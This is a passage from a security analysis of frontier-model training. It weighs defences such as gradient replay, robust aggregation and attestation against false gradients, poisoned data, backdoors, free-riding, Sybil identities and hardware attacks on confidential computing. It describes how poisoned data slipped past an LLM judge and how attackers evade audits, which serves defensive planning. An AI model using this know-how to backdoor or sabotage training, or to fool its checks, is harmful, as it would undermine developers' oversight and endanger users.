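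Poison in post-training data can be even harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers gave it an exact description of the attack. Poisoning will therefore probably remain easier than false gradients for an attacker who wants a simple backdoor and can get text into the training set.

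Better monitoring could also make all covert sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects this to be possible, but warns that missile strikes might then be the only way to stop a rival's project, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A developer that accepted this reasoning might hesitate to make its training impossible to sabotage. The concern applies only weakly to gradient checks, though, because they leave power, cooling and buildings exposed and also have an ordinary use in catching faulty chips.

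A developer may not notice a change in the order of attacks early enough to respond. Engineers can't easily add repeatable training or the exchange of individual gradients halfway through a run, because both affect the design of the training software. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends that the United States develop strong protections before it needs them, without necessarily using them all straight away. A developer could do the same with replay by building and testing it now and running it at a low rate.

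### A break-even rule

A defence is worth its cost if the loss it prevents on average is larger. For a defence against false gradients, that means

p × r × L > c

where:

- p is the chance, over the whole run, of a gradient attack that would do its damage if nothing stopped it and wouldn't simply move elsewhere
- r is the share of such attacks that the defence stops
- L is the loss from one successful attack
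- c is the cost of the defence

For a defence that costs $4.7 million and stops 60 percent of attacks, p must exceed 1.7 percent if a successful attack would ruin the whole run, which makes L $470 million. If the attack would instead plant a backdoor that eventually did $10 billion of damage, p need only exceed 0.08 percent. The table applies the rule to several of the defences priced earlier, again with r at 0.6.

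| Defence | Cost | Minimum p if L is $470 million | Minimum p if L is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying 0.1% of replica-steps | $470,000 | 0.17% | 0.008% |
| Replaying 1% of replica-steps | $4.7 million | 1.7% | 0.08% |
| A 65th replica for audits | $7.3 million | 2.6% | 0.12% |
| Coordinate-wise median, with the batch equal to N | $134 million | 48% | 2.2% |

The median seems worse than the table suggests, because a patient attacker can get a small, consistent bias past it, and r would then be far below 0.6.

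One way to estimate p is to multiply three probabilities. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that someone takes over a node and wants to corrupt the model, that one in five such attackers would do it by tampering with gradients, and that one in four of those would give up if a defence blocked that method. Then p is 0.5 percent, and a $4.7 million defence is worth buying only if L is more than about $1.6 billion. All three inputs are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of three could reverse the decision. If a blocked attacker would switch to a less harmful attack instead of giving up, the reduction in harm should count as well.

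The losses vary even more than the probabilities. Reversing one replica's gradient for the whole run wastes about $15 million, and p would have to exceed 52 percent to justify spending $4.7 million on that threat alone. The larger defences are worth buying only against expensive failures, such as an unusable model or a backdoor in a widely used product.

A developer also bears only part of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in wartime, which wouldn't affect the company's peacetime profits. Competition also discourages security spending, because a company that spends heavily when its rivals don't may fall behind. If a backdoor would do $10 billion of damage but the developer would bear only $500 million of it, the developer's break-even p is 1.6 percent, while society's is still 0.08 percent. Governments might reasonably pay for or require protection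 that isn't worth buying for the company's sake alone.

Estimates of how much a defence delays training should include false alarms. If a check slows a 100-day run by 1 percent, false alarms that stop the run for 24 hours in total would double the delay.

Nobody knows p. Banerjee notes that there are few public examples of states sabotaging one another's technology programmes, and a successful covert attack might never become public. p could also rise suddenly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race for advanced AI would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and a state close to war would have much more reason to sabotage its opponent. A developer can calculate r for replay against an attack of a given length, but for robust aggregation it has to rely on small experiments. It can estimate the cost of a ruined run fairly well, but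 can hardly estimate the damage from a future backdoor.

The rule also treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) added a rational attacker to a standard model of security spending and found that the defender should usually spend substantially more as a result. A slight change in the system's initial vulnerability could also make the best level of spending jump. These results concern security in general, so they don't show that the extra money should go to gradients, but they do suggest considering a range of attacker responses before setting a budget.

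### What experts rank first

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts what the whole field of AI security should work on. Five interviews helped produce an initial list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts. In all, they scored 68 projects with the formula

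cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

They converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. The table shows the four highest scores on each measure.

| Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | A public hub of AI security resources | 2.29 |
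| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI labs | 46.75 | Ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| Rules for how AI models interact with the outside world | 46.00 | Specifications for top-level red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 1.27 |
| Confidential computing (hardware isolation for data in use) | 42.73 | AI-specific advice on responding to incidents | 1.00 |

None of the paper's listed priorities concerns gradients. The closest are confidential computing, which could make a node harder to subvert, and incident response, where the paper suggests rehearsing for a compromised training pipeline. The paper gives scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, so the experts may have rated gradient integrity lower, or they may never have considered it.

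The exact order of the projects deserves little weight. If one of 14 raters changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average importance would rise by 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. The cost-effectiveness scores depend heavily on effort and existing work. The resource hub came first despite an importance of only 8.75, while confidential computing scored 0.02. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited through professional networks, and that confidential projects are hard to count. They disclose that some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits, both of which rank near the top. Independent reviewers at RAND checked the paper with that conflict in mind.

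The formula is also a poor fit for a developer's decision because it lowers a project's score when other people are already working on it. That makes sense for someone looking for a neglected problem, but a developer benefits from other people's work on confidential computing because it makes the technology easier to adopt. The ranking supports putting general security and preparation for incidents ahead of specialised defences, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to spend $470,000 on replay.

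### An order of spending

The table lists the steps a single developer could take, beginning with those that need the least evidence of a threat.

| Step | Added cost in the example run | When to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the management plane, credentials and checkpoint store, and limit egress | Mostly staff time | Always |
| Exchange individual gradient slices and log each replica's gradient length | Less than 1% of step time on a fast network | Unless slow links between racks or buildings make it expensive |
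| Shrink oversized gradients before averaging | Close to zero | Once the logs show how long honest gradients get |
| Make training repeatable bit for bit | Less than 0.01% of step time in ByteDance's tests, plus engineering | Almost always, because it also speeds up debugging |
| Replay 0.1% of replica-steps on separate machines | $470,000 | If p could plausibly exceed 0.17%, or a backdoor could cost billions |
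| Replay 1%, or add a 65th replica | $4.7 million to $7.3 million | If easier routes to the same goal are closed, or there is a specific warning of sabotage |
| Use robust aggregation | From $1.6 million for a light trimmed mean to $134 million for a median, with the batch equal to N | If an attacker might control several replicas, most would stay honest, and replay would be too slow |

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting the management plane on an isolated network with the highest level of protection and treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. These measures come first because they also protect the weights, the data and the code.

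Logging comes next because it is cheap and improves later decisions. The developer can also use the logs to set a limit on gradient length, which stops crude attacks but not a small bias repeated over many steps.

Replay can catch that push if training is repeatable. Banerjee and Aarne say that a model is much harder to verify during training than afterward, because its weights keep changing and there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. They think repeatable runs that auditors can check independently are promising but need more research. The developer can start by replaying a small sample and replay more if something looks wrong. Replaying 2 percent of the work for one week would cost about $660,000.

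Robust aggregation is the lowest-priority defence for this kind of cluster. Its main advantage over replay is that it acts before a false gradient changes the model, but that matters less once a length limit is in place and the developer keeps clean checkpoints. A trimmed mean costs less than some forms of replay, but if it drops only one value at each end, it protects against only one bad replica. The case for robust aggregation is stronger if several replicas might send false gradients at once, or if returning to an old checkpoint would cost more than the defence.

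### How a sound defence can still fail

Replay gives false reassurance if the developer runs it on machines that the attacker also controls. If the attacker has subverted 1 percent of the nodes, and the developer picks 128 nodes at random from the same cluster as an audit replica, there is a 72 percent chance that the replica includes at least one subverted node. If that node can coordinate with the one under audit, it may be able to reproduce the false result. Even separate machines don't help if they send their results to a log the attacker can edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, and it would suit gradient fingerprints too.

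Robust aggregation fails if most of the replicas are subverted. The usual calculations assume that each replica is subverted independently. If each of 64 replicas had an independent 2 percent chance of being subverted, the chance of losing half would be practically zero. But all 64 normally run the same software image, so a 1 percent chance that someone has tampered with it is a 1 percent chance that every replica is subverted. Building a second image from separately checked source code would help, but both images may still depend on the same accelerator firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only a few vendors supply the key hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage.

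The developer may also receive a true alarm and dismiss it. The example run is expected to have about 80 incidents of silent data corruption, so engineers will soon learn that a mismatch usually means a bad chip. An attacker can exploit that assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues even suggest cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often. Lost training time adds pressure to clear an alarm quickly, as the Foundation for American Innovation warns.

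However, keeping one node out of the cluster for two weeks costs only about $8,000 at $24 an hour, and doing this for all 80 suspect nodes would cost about $645,000. The developer could replace each suspect node with a spare, which would give the security team time to examine the suspect node's software and firmware before wiping anything.

The developer can plant false alarms to test whether people respond properly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing data filters with known malicious samples. For gradients, the security team could secretly insert a wrong fingerprint into the audit records without changing the model. If the engineers blame the chip, replace the node and investigate no further, they would probably do the same in a real attack.

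## Training shared by parties that do not trust one another

A developer that owns its whole cluster can put most of its security budget into keeping attackers off the nodes. Owners who contribute machines to a shared run can't rely on this, because each fully controls its own machines and the others can't inspect them. A participant can send false gradients without breaking into anything. Participants also often receive the weights in order to train them, so they may have nothing to steal, which makes false gradients the direct threat.

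More money is also at stake. Suppose four companies share the example run and each supplies 16 of the 64 replicas, so that each controls a quarter of the average. A company that reverses its gradients could waste up to half the run, or $235 million, compared with about $15 million for a single replica. A company that skips its share of the work saves about $118 million.

### Who holds the weights and who gains by cheating

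| Kind of run | Who holds the weights | Who could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Open volunteer run | Usually every participant, and later the public | Vandals, and anyone who wants a backdoor in a free model that many people will use |
| Paid network | Usually every participant | Participants who collect payment for work they skipped |
| Company consortium | Usually every member | A member that would rather use its chips for its own model, or that wants to hold the others back |
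| Joint project between states | Every state, or only a shared facility | A state that wants a backdoor in a system its partners will rely on, or wants the project to fail |

Some projects keep the full weights from participants. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe an open run in which each contributor's node held only a few of the model's layers. The operator kept the first and last layers on its own cloud machines, so contributors couldn't assemble the whole model even by pooling everything they had. Theft is still worth preventing in a run like this, so spending on gradient integrity competes with spending on theft prevention. States that train separately and only check each other's declared runs have a different problem, because neither contributes gradients to the other's model.

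### Free-riding

A free-rider skips the work and sends plausible numbers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this in a paid network. A participant can copy someone else's update before the round closes, or register under several names and submit the same update under each. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe another way, in which participants do almost nothing until training is nearly finished and then claim a share of the result.

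Free-riders can do far more harm than they intend. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, workers that sent zeros in place of gradients raised the final loss only from 3.82 to 3.94, but workers that reused their values from 100 steps earlier raised it to 10.2, close to the loss from random guessing. These workers held only part of the model, so other layers received their old values as input, and those values belonged to different text.

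Testing whether an update improves the model doesn't catch a copy of another participant's update, because the copy improves the model as much as the original. The other participants need a way to check whether the sender did the work it was given.

### Random checks by other participants

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a defence that doesn't require anyone to trust a particular participant. It combines a robust rule with replay, and it works only if attackers control less than half of the participants. One step runs as follows:

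1. A public random seed determines which examples each participant must use. Everyone has the full dataset, so anyone can later recompute anyone else's gradient.
2. Each participant cuts its gradient into slices, publishes a hash of each slice, and sends each slice to the participant responsible for combining it.
3. That participant combines all the versions of the slice with a rule called CenteredClip, which limits how far any one version can pull the result. It publishes a hash of the result before sending it out.
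4. The participants jointly draw random numbers that none of them can predict or control. The draw sets a random direction, and each participant reports how strongly its version of each slice pulled the result in that direction. If the result is correct, the pulls cancel and the reports add up to zero.
5. The same draw picks a few validators and a target for each. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step, and compares the hashes.
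6. If a validator accuses its target, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient. The group bans the target if the gradient was false, and bans the accuser if it was correct.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this by pretraining ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines, seven of them malicious, with one validator per step. The attackers reversed their gradients, all pushed in the same random direction, or trained on false labels. Each attack raised the loss for a while before training recovered. A larger test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators. The group banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps.

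The robust rule added less than 3 percent to the time per step, or less than 4 percent during an attack. The validators also used 1/16 of the computing power. Without an attack, the defence raised the loss by at most 1.3 percent.

The defence did less well against subtle attacks. In an image-classification test, colluding attackers kept their gradients within the normal range, and a single validator wasn't enough to guarantee recovery. Two were enough, but they took up an eighth of the computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues left this attack out of the language-model tests because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange of gradients at every step. Like any exact replay, the protocol also requires honest machines to produce identical results, which is hard when the participants own different chips.

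### Checking a pipeline

Gorbunov and colleagues' method assumes that each participant can compute a whole gradient. In pipeline training, each worker has only its own stage, or group of layers. Workers pass activations, the intermediate results of their layers, forward through the stages and pass gradients backward. Several workers may hold copies of the same stage, but each processes different text, so there is no second copy of a worker's output to compare it with. Duplicating all the work would provide one but halve the speed.

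Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their detector, SENTINEL, to avoid the duplication. All traffic between stages passes through trusted machines called verifiers, which compare each message with the running average of earlier ones. They use four measures, including the share of numbers whose sign is opposite to the average's. A verifier sets its limits from the normal spread of recent messages and bans a worker after five violations, or at once for an extreme one. When it catches a false activation, it alerts later verifiers so that they do not count inherited errors against honest workers.

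Most of the tests below used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Between 25 and 37.5 percent of the workers at the attacked stages were malicious, though they usually didn't all attack at once.

| Test | Attackers caught | Share of banned workers who were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 128 workers, false activations of 12 kinds | 92–100% | 85–100% |
| 128 workers, gradients disguised as normal variation | 75–79% | 100% |
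| 128 workers, reversed gradients or random sign flips | 0% | – |
| 256 workers, noise added to activations | 26% | 100% |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 64 workers, old activations | 100% | 38% |
| 4 billion parameters, 176 workers, mixed false activations | 69% | 95% |

In the test with old activations, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but most of the workers it banned were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks SENTINEL missed did little harm to the loss. That is reassuring about sabotage but gives little information about backdoors, which they left for future work.

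SENTINEL is cheap to run. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour and a worker $1.21. At those prices, the 32 verifiers in one of their 128-worker tests would add about 3 percent to the cost of the workers. Some pipeline systems already need similar machines to relay messages.

But SENTINEL requires a good deal of trust. Someone honest has to run the verifiers, the first layer and the last two layers, and only honest workers can take part in the first 1,000 steps. SENTINEL also does not cover the averaging between copies of a stage. A worker could pass on correct activations but send a false gradient to be averaged, so the participants would also need a robust rule for combining gradients.

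### How large open runs checked contributions

Until recently, the large internet runs avoided most of these problems by approving every participant, as INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion) did. Lidin and colleagues' 2025 run let anyone join, but its model had only 1.2 billion parameters. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues) reported an open run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

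Both of these open runs used a paid system called Gauntlet. A validator takes a participant's update Δ and measures how much a small step in that direction improves the model:

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the current weights, β is the size of the step and L is the loss on a small sample of text. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own data and computes the score on both that data and random data. An honest update should lower the loss more on the assigned data than on the random data, which a copied update does not do. In the 72-billion-parameter run, Gauntlet also rescaled the updates so that no participant could dominate the average by submitting an enormous one. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the validator accepted about 17. The run accepted at most 20 updates per round, so participants whose updates were left out weren't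 necessarily cheating.

These tests are better at catching free-riding than backdoors. A participant could train on its assigned data plus some poisoned examples and still submit an update that improves the model on ordinary text. In the *Ghost in the Cloud* experiments, one participant's backdoor usually passed a server's quality and safety checks. Each accepted update in the Covenant run had about 6 percent of the weight in the average, nearly four times that of one replica in the example run.

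*Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) notes that validators can free-ride too, saving money by skipping the scoring and reporting a false result. It proposes requiring each validator to put down a deposit, which the validator loses if someone proves the report wrong. Honest checking is then more profitable than cheating as long as the expected penalty exceeds the potential gain from cheating.

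Avraham and colleagues relied mainly on controlling who could join. In 2026, they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributors' nodes. Their admission service verified each node's identity and checked that it ran an unmodified copy of the software. It could also shut out a misbehaving node by refusing to renew its credentials. Only the operator's machines did the averaging, so contributors couldn't falsify the combined result directly.

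But Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator had no direct way to confirm that an admitted node was doing its work. A contributor controls its own machine, so it might pass the software check with a genuine copy and then run an altered one. Each node's weight in the average also depended on its own software's count of the examples it had processed, which an altered copy could try to inflate.

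### What checks cost over slow links

Slow links change which checks add little overhead. In the Covenant run, participants trained alone for 30 steps over 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates. Each participant downloaded the accepted updates separately, so inspecting them required no extra traffic, unlike in a ring. The validator can also score updates without participants connecting at the same time. If a check delayed everyone by another 70 seconds per round, the share of time spent training would fall from 94.5 to about 90 percent.

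Extra computation also slows training less when chips spend much of their time waiting for communication, which took up 84 percent of each step in Gorbunov and colleagues' ALBERT-large test. Extra traffic is harder to accommodate. Avraham and colleagues estimated that each contributor needed at least 113 megabits per second, and they required 200. A check that doubled the traffic would raise the minimum to 226 and exclude some contributors who met the requirement.

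When participants exchange gradients less often, validators have to replay more of the training to catch cheating. If participants exchange gradients after every step, replaying 0.8 percent of the steps gives a 99 percent chance of catching someone who cheats on 600 of them. If each update covers 30 steps, the same cheating affects only 20 updates, and validators have to replay about a fifth of all updates to have the same chance. They could replay less if participants also published hashes of the steps in between.

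The participants should compare the burden of these checks with what they gain by pooling their machines. Four equal partners that lose 10 percent of their speed to checks still have 3.6 times the computing power that each has alone. But Avraham and colleagues' run used its chips only 63 percent as efficiently as a data centre would have, and any further checks would lower that figure.

### Fake identities and colluding majorities

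A rule that assumes an honest majority can fail if one attacker registers under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making each newcomer compute gradients that are left out of the average until its work has passed T random checks. A newcomer that fails any check is banned.

Suppose an attacker has one GPU and two names. At each step, it does the work for one name with probability p and for the other with probability 1 − p. The expected number of names that earn trust is

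pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

If T is 10, an attacker that puts all its work into one name gets one trusted name, while one that splits the work evenly between two names gets about 0.002 on average. An attacker's influence therefore depends on its computing power, however many names it uses. Gorbunov and colleagues call the method a heuristic and don't prove that it works. An attacker that becomes a validator can approve its own names without doing the calculation and use the freed computing power to support more names. A banned attacker can also return under a new name after another period of honest work.

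Gauntlet discourages participants from registering under several names by making payments grow with the square of a participant's score. If scores were proportional to computing power, one participant with ten GPUs would earn ten times as much as ten single-GPU participants combined. This does not deter a saboteur who is willing to lose some of that money.

SENTINEL needs honest workers to outnumber malicious ones at every stage of the pipeline, but even without fake names, attackers can form a majority at some stage by chance. Dolatabadi and colleagues fixed the number of attackers per stage in their main tests. The organizers of an open run can't do that because they don't know who the attackers are. If each worker had an independent 25 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that attackers made up at least half of some stage would be about 86 percent in a run with 16 stages and eight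 workers per stage. With 64 workers per stage, it would be far below 1 percent.

Consortium members know one another, so collusion is a bigger risk than fake identities. If two of four equal members collude, a robust rule can't identify which half is honest, and a colluding majority could vote to ban honest members. Replay is more useful here because it produces evidence. If the data are open to inspection, an honest minority can ask an outside auditor to recompute a disputed gradient.

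### Private data

Companies and states may want to train together because each has data it won't show the others. A validator then can't recompute a gradient, because it doesn't have the data.

Robust rules also work badly here, because honest gradients differ more. If only one of four companies has medical records, its gradients will often point in a different direction from the others', and a rule that discards outliers may throw away what that company joined to provide. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that, when participants' data differ and some participants are attackers, no method can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy.

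Privacy protection makes it harder to defend against malicious participants. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) explain in *GISKARD* that robust rules must compare individual updates, while privacy methods hide those updates because they can reveal training data. Participants can add random noise to their updates before sending them, but the noise makes honest updates vary more, so an attacker's updates are harder to distinguish from them.

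GISKARD avoids this by having small committees of participants compute an approximate median from encoded values that no member can read alone. For each parameter, the committees count how many participants' values are at or below a trial number, add noise to the count, and use it to decide which half of the range to search next. Finding a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 rounds. Touat and colleagues tested the method with up to a million participants. It works only if fewer than a quarter of participants are malicious, so a consortium of four can't have any. Because it returns a median, it can't distinguish an unusual but honest gradient from a false one.

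### When a consortium should pay for gradient integrity first

An outsider can still steal the model from whichever member has the weakest security, and the other members can't prevent that by spending more on their own sites. They should agree on a minimum standard before training starts. After that, a consortium should put gradient integrity ahead of further protection against theft if:

- every member will receive the weights anyway
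- at least one member could gain by skipping work, weakening the model or planting a backdoor
- the members, or an auditor they all accept, can see the training data and recompute gradients
- honest members control most of the machines, or the auditor can run replay independently

Suppose the four companies in the example run have links fast enough to average their gradients at every step, and an independent auditor runs the 65th replica described earlier. The audit would cost $7.3 million, or about $1.8 million per company. If one company faked the work of all 16 of its replicas, the audit would have a 99 percent chance of catching it within 12 minutes. If it faked only 1 percent of its work, it would save at most $1.2 million, and the audit would have the same chance of catching it within about a day. The audit would pay for itself if there was more than about a 6 percent chance that one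 company would otherwise skip its whole share.

Since replay can't detect poisoned data, the members should also agree on the dataset and record its hashes before training starts.

If the data must stay private, the members should first look for a place to train that they all trust with the data. If they can't find one, they can limit the length of each member's updates and test the model often, but neither measure would reliably stop a subtle backdoor. If they suspect half the machines could belong to colluding members and can't agree on an auditor, they shouldn't train together.

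## Training on machines hosted in another country

A consortium can't rely on robust aggregation if colluding members may own half its machines. A developer that trains on a cluster abroad has a worse problem, because the host (the state where the cluster is located, or a company that answers to that state) may control every machine. The host guards the building and may employ the technicians who install and repair the nodes, so it can reach the machines without breaking in.

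### Who builds abroad, and for what

The clearest example is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the campus and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project, and the American partners include OpenAI and Oracle.

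If each accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the example run would need 131 megawatts, so it would fit within the first 200 megawatts.

The public statements suggest that the cluster will serve models rather than train them. Oracle's chairman said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models, and The Straits Times mentions no plan to train frontier models there. Anthropic's models also serve customers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres in many regions. But accelerators that serve a model can usually train one too. The distinction is even less clear for reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating answers, which a developer could do abroad.

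Cheap electricity is a weak reason to train abroad. The example run would use about 315 gigawatt-hours, so a price 5 cents lower per kilowatt-hour would save $16 million, or 3 percent of the run's cost. Investment and speed may matter more. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI also has large plans in the United States, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100 chips by late 2028.

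A foreign site can also face threats unrelated to the host's loyalty. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Emirati officials now expect to spread the project's later phases over several sites, according to The Straits Times. That would limit the damage from one strike, but a visiting developer would have more buildings to watch.

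### Why robust aggregation fails

A median protects the model only while most of the values come from honest replicas. If the host controls all 64 replicas, it can set the median to whatever it wants. Comparing nodes with one another also fails, because the host can make them agree. A limit on gradient length doesn't help either, because the host can change the code that applies it.

Splitting the run between two countries restores some protection. If 48 replicas run at home and 16 abroad, the honest replicas have a clear majority. But computing a median requires each foreign gradient separately, so the foreign site would have to send home 32 terabytes (TB) every 43 seconds, or about 744 gigabytes (GB) a second. The site could instead send a single sum at 46 GB a second, and the developer could limit the sum's length, but that would stop only crude attacks. If 33 or more of the replicas were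 abroad, the host's gradients would determine the median, and the developer's own would count as outliers.

The host can also plant a chosen behaviour more easily than an intruder on one node can, because it can collect every slice of the current weights. It can work out the attack on its own machines and keep it going for all 100 days.

The developer therefore needs evidence that the host can't produce on its own. The developer can get some of it from the chips' manufacturers, its own staff on site, and machines in a country it trusts.

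### What attestation shows

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running. It normally comes with confidential computing, which uses isolation and encryption to protect code and data from the machine's operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this technology separates the roles of the cloud company that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it, and the customer who controls the data.

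On a server with Nvidia's recent Blackwell accelerators, attestation works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturers build secret signing keys into the processor and the accelerators.
2. When the node starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs it. The accelerators sign a report on their own firmware and settings.
3. The developer checks from home that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the hash matches the software it approved.
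4. Only then does the developer send the keys that decrypt the weights and training data.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Attestation therefore doesn't show that each later calculation was right. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the approved software an hour after launch, the signature remains valid. A defective chip can also run the approved software and return wrong numbers, and the approved software can train on poisoned data.

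Attestation is more useful to a developer if the approved program also signs hashes of the data it reads and the results it produces. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a small prototype that used security chips found on most server motherboards to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. The prototype covered only fine-tuning, had no outside audit and didn't detect poisoned data. It also relied on the security chip, to which the host has physical access.

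### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on one server with eight Blackwell accelerators, first with confidential computing and then without it.

| Job | Extra time with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (only part of it is active for each word) | 11% |
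| Serving a model, with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Serving a model, with standard software | 30–40% |

Arithmetic ran at full speed, and the extra training time came entirely from encrypting the traffic between accelerators, which training produces in large amounts. An overhead of 11 to 13 percent would cost the example run $52 million to $61 million, several times the cost of replaying 1 percent of its work.

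The example run has 8,192 servers, but this test did not measure traffic between servers. Confidential computing on this hardware blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and the network card, so the data has to pass through the processor over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB a second per accelerator, or 80 GB a second per node.

How much this matters depends on how the developer divides the model. Averaging gradients sends 31 GB out of each node per step and brings about as much back, which would take less than a second. Under ZeRO stage 3, which fetches every layer's weights from other nodes, each node would have to receive 2 TB per step. That would take 25 seconds of a 43-second step, not counting outgoing traffic. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to remove this detour, but their hardware didn't yet support it.

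Older estimates of the slowdown were much higher. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training steps on four accelerators took 8.68 times as long on average. For one language model, GPT-2 XL, they took about 42 times as long, which fell to three times when the researchers combined the gradients into fewer, larger transfers. Nvidia hadn't released the drivers the researchers needed, so they imitated the encryption with their own software. The Blackwell measurements are a better guide to a single server. But the researchers also expected the processor's encryption to become the main bottleneck once gradients travel between servers, and the newer tests don't contradict that.

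### Physical attacks

These protections were designed for customers who distrust the cloud company's software and administrators. A host that keeps the machines in its own building can also physically open the machines. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Research designs often do the same. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, assumes that the attacker controls the host machine's software but excludes hardware tampering.

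In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that showed how much this exclusion matters. They used cheap equipment to observe the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Identical data produced identical encrypted data, and the researchers used those patterns to recover secret keys. According to The Hacker News (2025), these sometimes included the attestation keys of fully updated machines that Intel and AMD still classed as trustworthy.

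A host with a stolen attestation key could sign a statement that a node is protected when it isn't. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's chips. This is possible because even Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for isolation. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory.

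Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. The weakness comes from a design choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this form of encryption lets processors protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed, but is less resistant to physical attack. *πCreds* (June 2026) still described the theft of attestation keys as practical and said that it "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

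*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that customers have to trust the cloud company to guard its hardware. That is sensible advice for a bank that worries about hackers or a single dishonest technician, but it doesn't help a developer that distrusts the cloud company itself.

If a developer records the identity of every processor before shipping it, a stolen key can authenticate only one node. But one node may be enough for a thief if the whole model passes through it. Better hardware could help more. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection inside accelerators and mention Ascend-CC, a research design that doesn't rely on the main processor, but they warn that such features take years to develop. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth in importance among all their proposed projects.

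### The dispute over insiders at cloud companies

Developers already face a milder form of this problem at home, because they keep weights in other companies' data centres. In late 2025, a critic accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy, which promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and could extract Claude's weights if a senior executive supported it. The critic estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year.

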